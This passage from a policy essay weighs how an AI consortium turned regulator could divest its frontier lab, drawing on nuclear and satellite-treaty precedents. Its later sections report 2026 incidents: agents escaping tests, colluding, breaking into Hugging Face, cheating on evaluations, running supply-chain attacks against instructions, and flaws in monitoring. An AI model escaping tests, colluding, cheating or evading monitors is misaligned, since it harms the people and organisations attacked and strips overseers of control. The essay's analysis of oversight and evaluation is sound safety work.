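| 10% | 1.4 years | 1.0 years | 0.9 years |
| 1% | 2.9 years | 2.0 years | 1.7 years |
| 0.1% | 4.3 years | 3.0 years | 2.6 years |

Ho and colleagues cite research suggesting that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, or 3.2-fold a year. Cheaper chips presumably account for some of that, so the evidence probably supports at most about a threefold yearly improvement from better methods alone. The evidence is also from 2023 or earlier, and part of it concerns image recognition.

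If licensees kept their methods secret and the lab made no progress of its own, it would fall further behind. With efficiency doubling each year, the lag would grow by about 0.3 years annually, from 2 years at conversion to 3.5 years after five years.

Models two or three years behind the frontier would be adequate for much research into how flaws arise, and they would hardly compete with the licensees' models. But the lab could not use them to get early warning of a danger that appears only at the frontier. The regulator would depend on access to the licensees' models for that.

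These models would not be small by older standards. If the largest run used 10^27 FLOP, the lab could use 10^25, which is ten times the limit that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed for everyone except MAGIC. The models would still be cheap compared with a full lab. If the largest run cost $1.1 billion, as Abecassis and colleagues projected for 2026, a run at the cap would use 1% of the compute and cost about $11 million. A hundred such runs would cost less than 1% of the $118 billion in licensee revenue assumed in the levy example, excluding salaries.

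A cap on each training run has loopholes. A hundred runs at the cap use as much computing as one frontier run, so the staff could build a frontier model by starting each run from the previous run's weights. They could also train a small model on answers from a licensee's large one, giving it abilities it would not have gained from its own computing alone. The cap should therefore count all the computing used to produce a model's starting weights, and the lab should need separate permission to train on answers from a licensee's model.

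### Where safety research becomes capability research

Even under a compute cap, the laboratory could make discoveries that have uses beyond safety. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC's research thoroughly vetted before anyone shares it, even with scientists from member countries, because its methods for making do with smaller models could also strengthen the largest ones. Ho and colleagues would publish the Project's safety findings, but they suggest that member states could own or cheaply license its other innovations with commercial value, so they apparently expected a safety laboratory to produce some.

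Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a well-known example. People compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Researchers developed the method partly to get AI systems to do what people want, and it helped turn language models that merely continued text into popular chatbots.

Some of a safety lab's everyday work has the same double use. Ho and colleagues count training methods that make systems more reliable as a safety measure, but a more reliable model can also work for longer without supervision, which makes it more useful and perhaps more dangerous. Developers could also use a lab's evaluations for training. If the lab writes a difficult hacking test that a computer can score automatically, a developer could train a model to hack by rewarding it for passing.

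Sorting projects into safety and capability by subject would therefore be hard. The staff could instead train capped models with and without a new method and compare how much computing each needs to reach the same ability. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, a method that halves the computing needed is worth ln 2 / ln 5 = 0.43 years of growth, or about five months. The regulator might let researchers publish any method worth less than a month of growth (a computing saving of about 13%) and send the rest for review. This test would miss methods that help only very large models.

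A panel of outside scientists who took no money from licensees and reported to the member states would probably be the least bad choice to decide the cases sent for review. The laboratory's managers would understand the work best, but they would want credit for it. The licensees would understand it too, and each would want to have it before its competitors. Member states' officials would have less to gain personally, but they would need advice from experts, most of whom would work for the laboratory or a licensee.

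Even a good panel would struggle with a method that made models both safer and stronger. If the panel withheld it, licensees would go on building less safe models while the regulator secretly knew how to build better ones, but releasing it would help everyone move faster. The regulator could release the method and lower the limits on training compute to compensate, but it would need to know roughly how much stronger the method made a frontier model.

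### A nuclear regulator that tests but does not build

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had a research office for half a century without developing reactors. According to the NRC's *History*, the agency opened in January 1975, after Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress wanted the office to provide "an independent capability" for analysing safety information to support licensing, as quoted in a later NRC review of the research.

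According to an NRC guide with budget figures for 2009, officials considering a new reactor design may ask the research office to run experiments that confirm what the company has told them, or to calculate whether the design meets the rules. The NRC follows emerging technologies so that it can deal with safety problems before anyone uses them, but it does not develop new technologies itself.

The office also maintains its own computer models of fuel behaviour, coolant flow and severe accidents, as the NRC describes in *Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research*. Analysts can use these to check a company's safety case without relying on the company's software. Inspectors use full-scope simulators to learn how a plant operates and practise its emergency procedures. A safety lab would give licensing officers similar experience if it let them work with licensees' AI models.

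Under *42 USC 5845*, the director of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's research office recommends research that the commission needs for licensing and related regulation. Outsiders also review the office's work. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Review and Evaluation of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Safety Research Program* (2014) considered, among other things, whether the research was justified. An AI safety lab could copy both arrangements, so that researchers had to explain which licensing decisions a project would help with. That would make it harder to pass off capability research as safety work.

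The NRC had an easier problem, though. Engineers can calculate much of what a reactor will do from its design, whereas developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that some abilities become evident only after millions of people have used the model. The NRC can also draw on others' experience of building reactors through the research it shares with the Department of Energy and its national laboratories, universities, and the industry's own research institute. After a conversion, the regulator would probably find the best outside experience of building frontier models among its licensees.

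### How Euratom's laboratory stopped developing reactors

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre once developed its own type of reactor, called ORGEL, and later concentrated on safety. This makes it look like a closer precedent, but it did not give up ORGEL to become a neutral examiner, and its measurement work is older than ORGEL. The 1957 treaty that founded Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, provided for a centre to establish a standard system of nuclear measurements, according to the Joint Research Centre's *60 years of JRC Nuclear Safety and Security*.

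Work on ORGEL began in 1959. The reactor used heavy water to slow neutrons and an organic liquid to carry away heat, and Euratom hoped it would become the Community's own line of power stations. *The ORGEL Project* (Leny and Orlowski, 1971) explains why the Commission stopped it in June 1969. Electricity companies wanted proven designs, and by October 1969 the light-water reactors in operation, under construction or on order had a total capacity of about 82,000 megawatts. Member states had also lost interest or were backing their own designs, and the United States had cancelled a similar project in 1967. Leny and Orlowski had been the project's director and deputy director, so their view that its technical prospects were still good may be generous.

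In the dispute over ORGEL, German industry objected that an institution using public funds had no right to develop power reactors. Leny and Orlowski think this was probably behind the West German government's growing opposition. Industry was objecting to a public competitor, and nobody was complaining that a regulator was judging its rivals.

The centre turned to safety over many years. According to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission decided in 1971 to have the centre take on non-nuclear work and concentrate its research more on safety and on safeguards, which are checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. CORDIS's *Research and training programme (Euratom)*, an entry in the Commission's research database, reports that from 1973 to 1976 the centre's staff studied accidents in light-water and fast breeder reactors, with advice from reactor builders, licensing authorities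 and electricity companies. Another CORDIS entry describes technical support for the Commission's Safeguards Directorate. So after ORGEL, the centre served an inspectorate within the same institution and had no reactor line of its own to promote.

It was left with ESSOR, a large test reactor that had been under construction for ORGEL since 1963 and first ran at full power in the month the project ended. The European Commission (1982) still planned to use ESSOR for a series of safety experiments called Super-SARA, with the first tests in 1986. In February 1983, research ministers asked for a programme without Super-SARA. A month later, *The Future Activities of the Joint Research Centre* (European Commission, 1983) proposed spending more than 60% of the centre's effort on safety and the environment, and having an international team analyse the results of major reactor experiments around the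 world. It also set out the steps for decommissioning ESSOR.

The centre kept useful expertise without a reactor line, but it took 14 years to settle what to do with its most expensive equipment. By 1983 its programme also included solar energy and remote sensing for agriculture. The European Commission insisted that the programme must not be simply a collection of minor activities. A former AI consortium would similarly have to decide what to do with its chips, and the most tempting use for spare ones would be to train larger models. Selling or leasing most of them when it converts might protect a compute cap better than a written rule.

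## The case for giving up development entirely

A regulator that kept a safety lab would still have a research budget to defend and researchers who wanted more computing power. After divestment it would have neither, and it would own nothing that its decisions could make more valuable.

The case for divestment holds even if the regulator's officials are honest. When a regulator with a full lab refuses a company permission for a large training run, it may have found a real danger or it may be protecting its own lead. The company can't tell which, and neither can a government outside the consortium, which until recently could not let its own companies build at all. A regulator that owns no lab has no lead to protect, and nobody has to police a boundary between its inspectors and its engineers.

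However, a regulator can have a stake in a developer without running it. For example, the owners of INTELSAT, the satellite organisation on which Forethought modelled its project, were mostly government agencies and national telephone monopolies, known as signatories. To serve a country, a rival satellite company needed radio frequencies, ground stations and a connection to the telephone network there, and it often had to get them from one of these owners. GAO's *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996), a report by the US Congress's audit office, concluded that the owners might have a financial incentive to favour INTELSAT. COMSAT, the American signatory, denied that INTELSAT's advantages were necessarily unfair, arguing that INTELSAT also had to serve the whole world without discriminating on price.

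A regulator that sold its laboratory for shares in the buyer, or for a royalty on the buyer's sales, would be in much the same position as those telephone monopolies. To remove the conflict, it would have to sell the laboratory for cash or give it away. Preferably, it would pass any cash to the member states.

### Who would get what

The consortium designs do not set out how to dispose of a laboratory, so the allocations below are inferences.

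| Form of divestment | Weights | Chips | Staff | Unpublished safety knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | The buyer | The buyer | Mostly the buyer | The buyer, and the regulator if it keeps copies |
| Spin-off to member states | A copy for each state that takes part | The states that host the data centres | National laboratories | Each national laboratory, unevenly |
| Transfer to a second international body | The new body | The new body | The new body | The new body, and the regulator by agreement |
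| Closure | Nobody, or a sealed archive | Whoever buys or leases them | Licensees, universities and other employers | An archive, if the staff have time to write one |

Safety knowledge is the easiest of these to share, because the regulator can keep test results and accident records whatever happens to the rest. Copying them before any negotiation starts would be sensible. But some of what the staff know will never have been written down, such as which warning signs turned out to be harmless, and they will take that knowledge with them if they leave. The next section considers how quickly a regulator's judgement would suffer without them.

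### The buyer's head start

Forethought's planned three- to tenfold computing advantage roughly indicates how far ahead a buyer would start. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, as in the compute-cap example, a company would need about 8 months to catch up with a run three times the size of its own and about 17 months to catch up with one ten times the size. The real gap would probably be longer, because the monopoly would have stopped companies from making runs they would otherwise have attempted.

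Negotiating the price could make this worse. A bidder would pay more for exclusive rights to the model, and even more if it expected lenient licensing. Member states would then pressure the officials who write the safety rules to get a good price from a company those rules are meant to restrain. Publishing the rules before inviting bids would help, but bidders would still press for exceptions.

The regulator could shrink the head start by giving licensees the consortium's less hazardous methods, or by selling the same weights to several companies. But each additional copy of the weights is another that someone could steal.

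### How INTELSAT became a company

INTELSAT is the closest precedent for an international monopoly that handed over its operations and left a treaty body in place. In 1962 the US Congress set up COMSAT, a private company, to build a global satellite system with other countries. Two years later the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that created INTELSAT. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The first satellite went up in 1965, and the network reached every inhabited continent in time to broadcast the 1969 moon landing. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and gave INTELSAT until 1979 to take over management from COMSAT.

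Member governments protected INTELSAT from most competition, partly by giving it a say over rival systems. According to *Market Developments in the Global Satellite Services Industry*, Hecker's 2005 testimony to Congress for GAO, INTELSAT was the only wholesale supplier of some services during the 1970s and early 1980s, such as relaying television between continents. Satellites then became cheaper. In 1984 President Reagan decided that competing systems were in the national interest, and in 1988 PanAmSat began launching its own satellites. Undersea fibre-optic cables took much of the telephone traffic.

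The new companies complained that INTELSAT often paid no tax, that nobody could sue it, and that its owners controlled access to their markets. INTELSAT's decision-makers also wanted to privatise, because an intergovernmental body reacted too slowly to competitors. Forethought explains that rich countries had lost interest as well. Competition had lowered their prices, and INTELSAT's rule against price discrimination meant it had to charge poorer countries the same low prices.

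The monopoly therefore ended partly because INTELSAT had succeeded and partly because its exclusive position had gradually weakened. Nobody feared what private operators might do with a satellite, so INTELSAT's members could treat privatisation as a question of prices and service. An AI consortium would have to consider the same questions about competition and also whether the buyer was safe.

### How many successors, and who should own them

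GAO thought two things would decide whether a breakup helped competition: how many new companies it created (the more the better) and how much of them the old organisation and its owners kept (the less the better). GAO also advised against shared directors and continuing business relationships, and wanted the old owners to have as little control as possible during the transition.

One study that GAO cited found that a global satellite company needed at least seven or eight satellites to survive. INTELSAT had 24, so it could perhaps have supported three viable companies.

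The US government proposed splitting INTELSAT into two roughly equal parts: a treaty organisation for basic services such as telephone calls, and a private company for newer ones such as video. After two or three years, INTELSAT and its signatories could own at most 20% of the company. GAO was unsure whether this limit was low enough, because several American rules treat a holding of 10% to 20% as a possible source of control. Officials admitted to GAO that other plans might have done more for competition, but did not expect INTELSAT's other members to accept them.

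A coalition of American satellite companies preferred creating at least two private companies alongside the treaty organisation. Signatories together could own up to half of each company, but any one signatory could invest in only one. GAO saw some merit in this, because a telephone monopoly that owned part of one company might have to admit the other to its market to do business abroad, and might then find it harder to keep out everyone else.

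On 18 July 2001, the treaty organisation INTELSAT transferred virtually all of its financial assets and liabilities to a company, Intelsat, Ltd. According to Hecker, the signatories received shares in proportion to their investments. The old owners therefore initially owned the new company, which is roughly what GAO had warned against. American law required a public share offering to dilute their ownership, but Congress relaxed this requirement in 2004, and four private investors bought the company in January 2005. An Intelsat official told GAO that the sale ended the former signatories' ownership. The company had passed from one small group of owners to a smaller one, without the wide public shareholding that Congress had originally planned.

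Some ties to INTELSAT outlasted ownership of its shares. Several people in the industry told GAO that telephone companies felt comfortable with a supplier they had used for decades, and a few pointed out that changing supplier could mean replacing expensive ground equipment. Access to foreign markets improved, but most of those GAO interviewed credited trade agreements and a general trend towards privatisation. Many thought the American law had made little or no difference. INTELSAT's sale is therefore weak evidence that separating an operator from its governmental owners will by itself give rivals a fair chance.

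An AI laboratory would be easier to divide than INTELSAT in one respect, because a consortium can give every successor company a copy of the same weights, while a satellite can go to only one. The consortium would still have to divide the chips and the staff. Each successor would also need about $40 billion a year to stay at the frontier, by the earlier estimate, so two or three successors might be the practical limit here too.

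### The overseer that the company paid for

INTELSAT's treaty organisation survived as ITSO, which has 149 member states and no longer runs satellites. Its task is to make sure that the company that took over INTELSAT's assets keeps the whole world connected, serves customers in countries that depend heavily on it, and gives everyone access without discrimination. The company accepted these duties in a contract, the Public Services Agreement, in return for the assets.

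The company also funds ITSO. The 2001 settlement fixed the funding for twelve years, after which the two sides had to negotiate it. This worked until 2019, when Intelsat refused to pay, according to ITSO's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). ITSO began arbitration to seek its money and the data it needed to check the company's performance. Intelsat then filed for bankruptcy in the United States, which suspended the case. ITSO relied on short-term settlements and support from some member states, and in 2025 ITSO still owed those states money.

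Intelsat had once agreed to report on its network plans, customers, revenue and quality of service, but it stopped sending all of this. Although a treaty backed its role as overseer, ITSO could not get enough information to determine in 2025 whether Intelsat had fully met its obligations. This is ITSO's account, and no arbitrator ever ruled on it.

SES, a satellite operator based in Luxembourg, bought Intelsat in July 2025 and took on its obligations. In December it agreed to pay ITSO $1.2 million a year for three years, in quarterly instalments, according to ITSO's *Report of the Director General on the Funding Agreement* (2026). ITSO describes its relationship with SES as much more constructive.

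That may not be entirely good for supervision. ITSO's *Contribution from the Director General on ToRs 1, 3 and 5* (2025), written shortly before the sale, describes a move from a mainly supervisory relationship to a cooperative one as the organisation's greatest opportunity, and suggests that it could be a major asset to the operator. It also calls for financial penalties if the operator fails in its duties. But ITSO has been short of money for six years and depends on one company for all its funding, so it has obvious reasons to put friendly relations with that company first.

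An AI regulator would be in a much stronger position than ITSO, because it could withdraw a licence. But it could lose much of that advantage if it sold its laboratory to one large company and then negotiated its budget with that company every few years. Without a laboratory, the regulator would be far cheaper to run, so member states could fund it directly or use a treaty to set a levy that no licensee could refuse to pay.

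### What the sale contract left out

The new company also received the use of INTELSAT's orbital positions and radio frequencies, which members call their Common Heritage. A government registers these with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, and can lose them if they go unused for too long, so companies do not own them outright. The United States and the United Kingdom hold the registrations on ITSO's behalf.

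The United Kingdom took over responsibility for 60 registered satellite networks and has four left, according to Ofcom's *Report to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (ITSO)* (2026). The ITU cancelled some of the other 56 because nobody had completed the paperwork or brought them into use in time, and cancelled others at Britain's request after Intelsat reviewed them. These were entries in a register, and many never had a working satellite, so the world lost fewer than 56 working networks. But by June 2025 none of the remaining four was in use. Three were suspended after satellites failed or left their orbits, and the fourth had a satellite in place that was not using the registered frequencies.

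Members saw part of this problem early. In March 2007 they approved an amendment under which, if Intelsat gave up a position, misused it or went bankrupt, only a company that had signed a public service contract with ITSO could take over the position. Two-thirds of the member states had to ratify the amendment, which took nearly ten years. By then ITSO had lost the position at 178 degrees east. On 12 January 2017, four days before the amendment took effect, the United States asked the ITU to cancel the registration at 177 degrees east, as ITSO's *Report of the Director General on the Amended Article XII (C)(II)* (2018) recounts. ITSO discovered the request only while making its usual checks.

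ITSO also has trouble making those checks. Its head reported in *Contribution from the Director General on ToRs 2, 4 6* (2025) that ITSO had difficulty getting the ITU's weekly bulletins and satellite coverage maps, and relied on friendly member states for help. This is a steep decline for an organisation that once ran the world's main satellite network. Lack of money may explain the decline better than divestment does, and nobody had planned for ITSO to remain a technical body. But the decline does show that expertise will not survive a sale just because the treaty organisation does, so somebody has to budget for keeping it.

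Bankruptcy exposed another gap, because American law allows a bankrupt company to reject some contracts that both sides are still carrying out. In October 2025, ITSO's *DG Contribution on Updates to the Recommendations from the Working Group* (2025) asked for a legal paper explaining why the Public Services Agreement should never count as such a contract. The question was still on ITSO's *Tentative Agenda* (2025) for its next assembly, more than two decades after the company signed the agreement.

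The buyer of an AI laboratory could go bankrupt too, and its creditors would want to sell the model to the highest bidder. The consortium's members would therefore need to decide before the sale who may take the weights if the buyer fails, gives up the work or changes hands. They would do better to put these terms in the buyer's licence than in the sale contract. The US communications regulator attached conditions about ITSO to some of Intelsat's satellite licences. When SES bought Intelsat, the regulator confirmed that these conditions still applied, according to ITSO's *Informe de la Directora General sobre la adquisición de Intelsat por SES* (2026), so ITSO did not have to renegotiate them with SES.

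### A residual body that came to oversee rivals

Inmarsat, a second treaty organisation, ran satellites for ships and later for aircraft. It also became a company, leaving the International Mobile Satellite Organization (IMSO), which has 98 member states, to oversee it. IMSO's original job was to ensure that Inmarsat kept providing distress and safety services at sea.

IMSO now also oversees Iridium, an American competitor, and more recently China's BeiDou, both of which the International Maritime Organization, the UN shipping agency, had recognised as providers for the worldwide maritime distress system. According to ITSO, IMSO updated its service agreements and changed its funding so that several operators contribute. IMSO receives each year's money in full at the start of the year. A body descended from one operator can evidently end up supervising that operator's rivals, as a consortium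 would have to do after a conversion.

Two features of this arrangement probably made it easier. First, a separate organisation decides which operators to recognise, so IMSO does not have the final say over whether a competitor of its old operator may enter. Second, IMSO checks a fairly narrow service, whereas an AI regulator would have to judge whether a new kind of system is safe at all. ITSO, which would like a similar relationship with SES, praises IMSO for working closely with its operators, but this praise is not evidence that IMSO treats Iridium and Inmarsat equally.

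### Keeping the laboratory in public hands

Member states might refuse to let any company buy the world's most capable model. They could divide the laboratory among themselves, so that each interested country gets a copy of the weights and some of the staff. The chips are harder to move, and under Forethought's plan half of them would already be in the United States. If the regulator also kept that plan's voting rules, the United States would own the strongest licensee while holding more power than any other member over the body that regulates it.

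In 1994 Inmarsat tried something similar on a smaller scale when it created an affiliate, ICO, to provide satellite service for handheld telephones. Inmarsat took 10.6% of the voting shares, and nearly 60% of its 79 signatories invested directly and together held well over 70%. GAO noted that these signatories were often the same agencies and telephone companies that controlled access to national markets, so they might admit ICO and keep out lower-priced competitors. These investors were also due a 17% return before ICO had earned any revenue.

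The United States agreed to ICO only on certain conditions, including equal market access for competitors and no subsidies from Inmarsat. Inmarsat's members accepted many of them, but in September 1995 two American departments found that ICO's founding documents did not fully include what the members had agreed. COMSAT did not report a correction until May 1996. Checking for subsidies would also have been difficult, because Inmarsat supplied ICO with planning and other services and had immunity from lawsuits. GAO wrote before ICO had started operating, so it was warning about incentives and had not found that anyone had acted on them.

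Moving the laboratory to a second international body would avoid a scramble between countries. The staff would stay together, the weights would remain under public control, and the regulator would treat the new body like any other licensee. The two bodies would follow GAO's advice by sharing no directors and doing no continuing business with each other, so the regulator could not rely on the laboratory to test other companies' models.

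The same governments would still pay for both the regulator and the laboratory, and their finance ministries would not welcome a decision to suspend the laboratory's licence. The regulator's board might resist that pressure better if its members had fixed terms and countries with no part in the laboratory chose some of them. This form of divestment still has an advantage over keeping a full lab inside the regulator, because a refusal to license the laboratory would at least have to happen in the open, between two organisations.

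### Closing the laboratory

Closure appeals most to people who think nobody should build these systems for a long time, if ever. In their view, a sale would put the most dangerous model in the world into commercial use, and a transfer to governments might be worse. Supporters of the 2025 plan for a halt led by the United States and China would want the consortium's laboratory to stop along with everyone else's.

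Deleting the weights could be fairly simple under Forethought's two-thirds rule for unlocking them. If members destroyed more than a third of the keys, the remaining keys could never unlock that copy. Showing that no other copy existed would be much harder, because the staff must have had an unlocked one whenever they ran the model. A sealed archive would let researchers return to the model if a related danger appeared later, but thieves or future governments could also try to open it.

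The staff would be the greater difficulty. If the regulator kept a ban like MAGIC's on former staff doing similar work elsewhere, it would waste much of the world's experience with advanced models and would probably have to compensate them. If it lifted the ban, most of them would presumably join licensees, so closing the development program would speed up the companies the regulator oversees.

Whether closing the regulator's own laboratory makes sense depends on what the regulator intends to license. If it will refuse every application for years, closing the laboratory is consistent with that policy and removes an obvious exception to it. If it will license others soon, closure stops only the developer that had moved most slowly and had no shareholders, while its competitors carry on. In that case, people who oppose all frontier development would do better to oppose the developer's conversion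 into a regulator.

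## Whether a regulator must build frontier models to judge them

A regulator can probably learn most of what it needs to know about frontier models without building any, as long as it can examine its licensees' models and records closely and hire people who understand them. The main exception is how large training runs go wrong, which is hard to learn from outside. Several organisations that train no frontier models tested or investigated them in 2026, and their results are the best evidence on this question. But nearly all of them worked at a developer's invitation, and a company that could lose its licence might cooperate less.

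### What frontier expertise consists of

Part of the expertise is predicting how capable a model will be from the computing used to train it. Developers train a series of small models and measure each one's loss, which is roughly how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Suppose that runs of 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP end with losses of 0.40, 0.32 and 0.256 above the lowest level any model could reach. Each tenfold increase in computing cuts the excess by a fifth, so a run of 10^26 FLOP should end at about 0.205. Anyone with the results of the first three runs can make this forecast, and a regulator that collected such results from every licensee might forecast better than any of them. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that OpenAI has released data on its models' perplexity, which is closely related to loss, so companies can evidently disclose some of this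 data.

Loss does not predict particular abilities well, such as breaking into a computer network. To forecast those, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models but does not train them, tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. At the slower rate, the tasks would become 2.8 times as long in a year, and at the faster rate 5.9 times as long. Two models that AISI tested that spring then exceeded even the faster trend. If AISI had trained its own frontier models, it would have had more measurements of loss, but it would still have needed to test models to learn what a given loss means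 for hacking.

People learn how training goes wrong mainly by building models. Engineers learn which sudden rises in loss will pass and which mean the data is corrupt. They also see models find ways to collect a reward without doing the task. An outsider who reads the records afterwards sees only what the developer chose to record. Someone the regulator hires from a developer brings this knowledge with them.

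Designing good tests depends much more on knowing the subject being tested and on sound experimental method than on building frontier models. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how AISI moved from adapting public hacking puzzles to building its own simulated networks, starting from an analysis of the risks. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI had help with its hardest network from the security company SpecterOps and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, neither of which trains frontier models.

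Developers have not been noticeably better at experimental method. In July 2025 AISI criticised many tests for scheming, or secret misbehaviour by a model, because they relied on anecdotes and had no control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* In a well-known Anthropic test from that period, researchers closed off one option after another until the models resorted to blackmail. They reasonably defended this as a way to show what could happen, but a licensing officer could not use it to estimate how often it would happen. Experience with its own models can even distort a developer's tests of other models. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic admitted that its set-up might have put OpenAI's at a disadvantage, especially in tasks that used external tools, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for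 security tests*.

Judging safeguards takes access and some skill at attacking systems. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two new security flaws in an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for users, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The testers first thought the flaws were harmless, but then built an attack around them that worked about half the time. In the summer of 2026 two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks to examine how it monitors its own AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. They found several flaws, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told the researchers it had fixed the flaws that affected its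 live safeguards, but they had not verified this.

A frontier laboratory ought to help a regulator most with recruiting, since the 1946 board expected able scientists to avoid an agency that only policed others. AISI is a partial counterexample. By February 2024 it had recruited leaders from Google DeepMind and Oxford, and by that May it had more than 30 technical researchers, according to AISI. But AISI could offer recruits original research and early access to new models, so its success is better evidence for a safety lab than for divestment.

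### What outsiders found in 2026

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes AISI's April tests of an Anthropic model. One set required the model to find a weakness in a computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, which would take a person about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

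With only ten attempts, 3 successes are compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The network also had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell whether it would succeed against a well-defended company. AISI expected more computing power during the attempts to raise the scores further. The model failed on a different network, designed to represent industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary office systems there, so AISI learned little about its ability to attack industrial ones.

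AISI then spent five months building a much better-defended network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would capture it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra captured it in all 12 attempts. The median attempt cost $168, so all 12 probably cost around $2,000, not counting the five months of staff time. Help Net Security reports that the models' usual safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI's forecast was wrong, but its test quickly revealed a large change in what models could do.

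Measuring what a model tends to do is harder than measuring what it can do. In September AISI reported on simulations in which GPT-6 Astra could attack software outside its assignment. The model completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will later install, in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-6 Astra still did it occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit.

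AISI's main worry about this result is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them. AISI also says that information from earlier incidents helped it assess the model, and that spotting entirely new kinds of failure is an unsolved problem. Incident reports from every licensee would therefore be very useful to a regulator designing tests, perhaps more useful than a model of its own.

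Testers must also check how a model got its score. AISI found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tests, and that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of them, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

METR had much deeper access to a developer when it investigated an incident from July 2026. A large group of OpenAI's agents had got out of a security test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They analysed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They concluded that roughly 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had communicated with each other, and that about 700 of these had joined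 the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, and much less to steal the answers. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the outside assessment informed its own analysis.

The investigators needed to use a model to find this out, but they did not need to have trained one. They spent about $400,000 in free credits, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol read the records, and METR says permission to use it without its cybersecurity restrictions was crucial. When Hugging Face analysed the attack, the safeguards on American frontier models hindered its work, so it used an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese company Z.ai, Axios reports. A regulator could avoid this problem by requiring licensees to provide unrestricted copies of their models for its own work.

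OpenAI decided how much METR could see. It originally planned a two-day visit and provided about 285 selected records. It later invited the investigators back twice and gave them a much fuller set, after which METR substantially revised its findings. The investigators could not query the main model involved or examine OpenAI's systems directly. Their agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, so they could not test whether outsiders can acquire the knowledge that depends most on building models. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, whose errors went unnoticed for some time.

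Depending on invitations also affected how METR wrote its report. METR knew the report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders again, and it admits that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. A regulator with a legal right of entry would have much less reason to worry about this.

METR is also running out of tasks that are long enough to test models. It rates models by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026 METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. To measure longer horizons, it needs longer tasks and probably skilled people to time on them. A regulator would need these too, even if it trained its own frontier models.

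Outsiders can lose control of a test as well. During a routine evaluation in 2026, agents that AISI was testing acted against real people and organisations. AISI describes this behaviour as sustained and new. OpenAI counts 19 events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another company's models. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of Sol's safeguards to measure its full ability. A regulator that runs tests like these needs very good security, whether or not it trains models.

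### What developers missed in their own models

A developer can build a model without understanding its behaviour. OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face during the attack, according to Fortune (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that agents colluded to cheat on tests throughout May and June, and that staff did not notice for weeks. After staff discovered an escape and cleaned up the affected system, the agents escaped again two days later, and staff missed that too.

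Anthropic also found problems late. In July it disclosed that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems during its security tests, in incidents going back to April. Help Net Security explains that an error had left a contractor's test environment connected to the internet. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. OpenAI has since accepted a 20% increase in computing for safety monitoring, but The Next Web describes another case that this monitoring did not uncover. The evidence linking that case to OpenAI's agents is suggestive but inconclusive.

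People at these companies knew exactly how the models had been built. The failures seem to have been mainly in monitoring and test security, and training models doesn't necessarily make people good at either. A supporter of a full lab could reply that OpenAI's engineers were busy with products and that a public laboratory would watch its models more carefully. It might, but the laboratory could watch its licensees' models just as carefully.

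However, the incidents don't show that experience building models is worthless. METR's investigators spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had compiled the data. They got the help they needed because those researchers were willing to explain.

### How quickly knowledge goes out of date

Suppose the developer stops training frontier models on the day it becomes a regulator. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a Capabilities Index, on which the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If that continues, the regulator's last model will be about 14 points behind the frontier after a year and about 28 after two.

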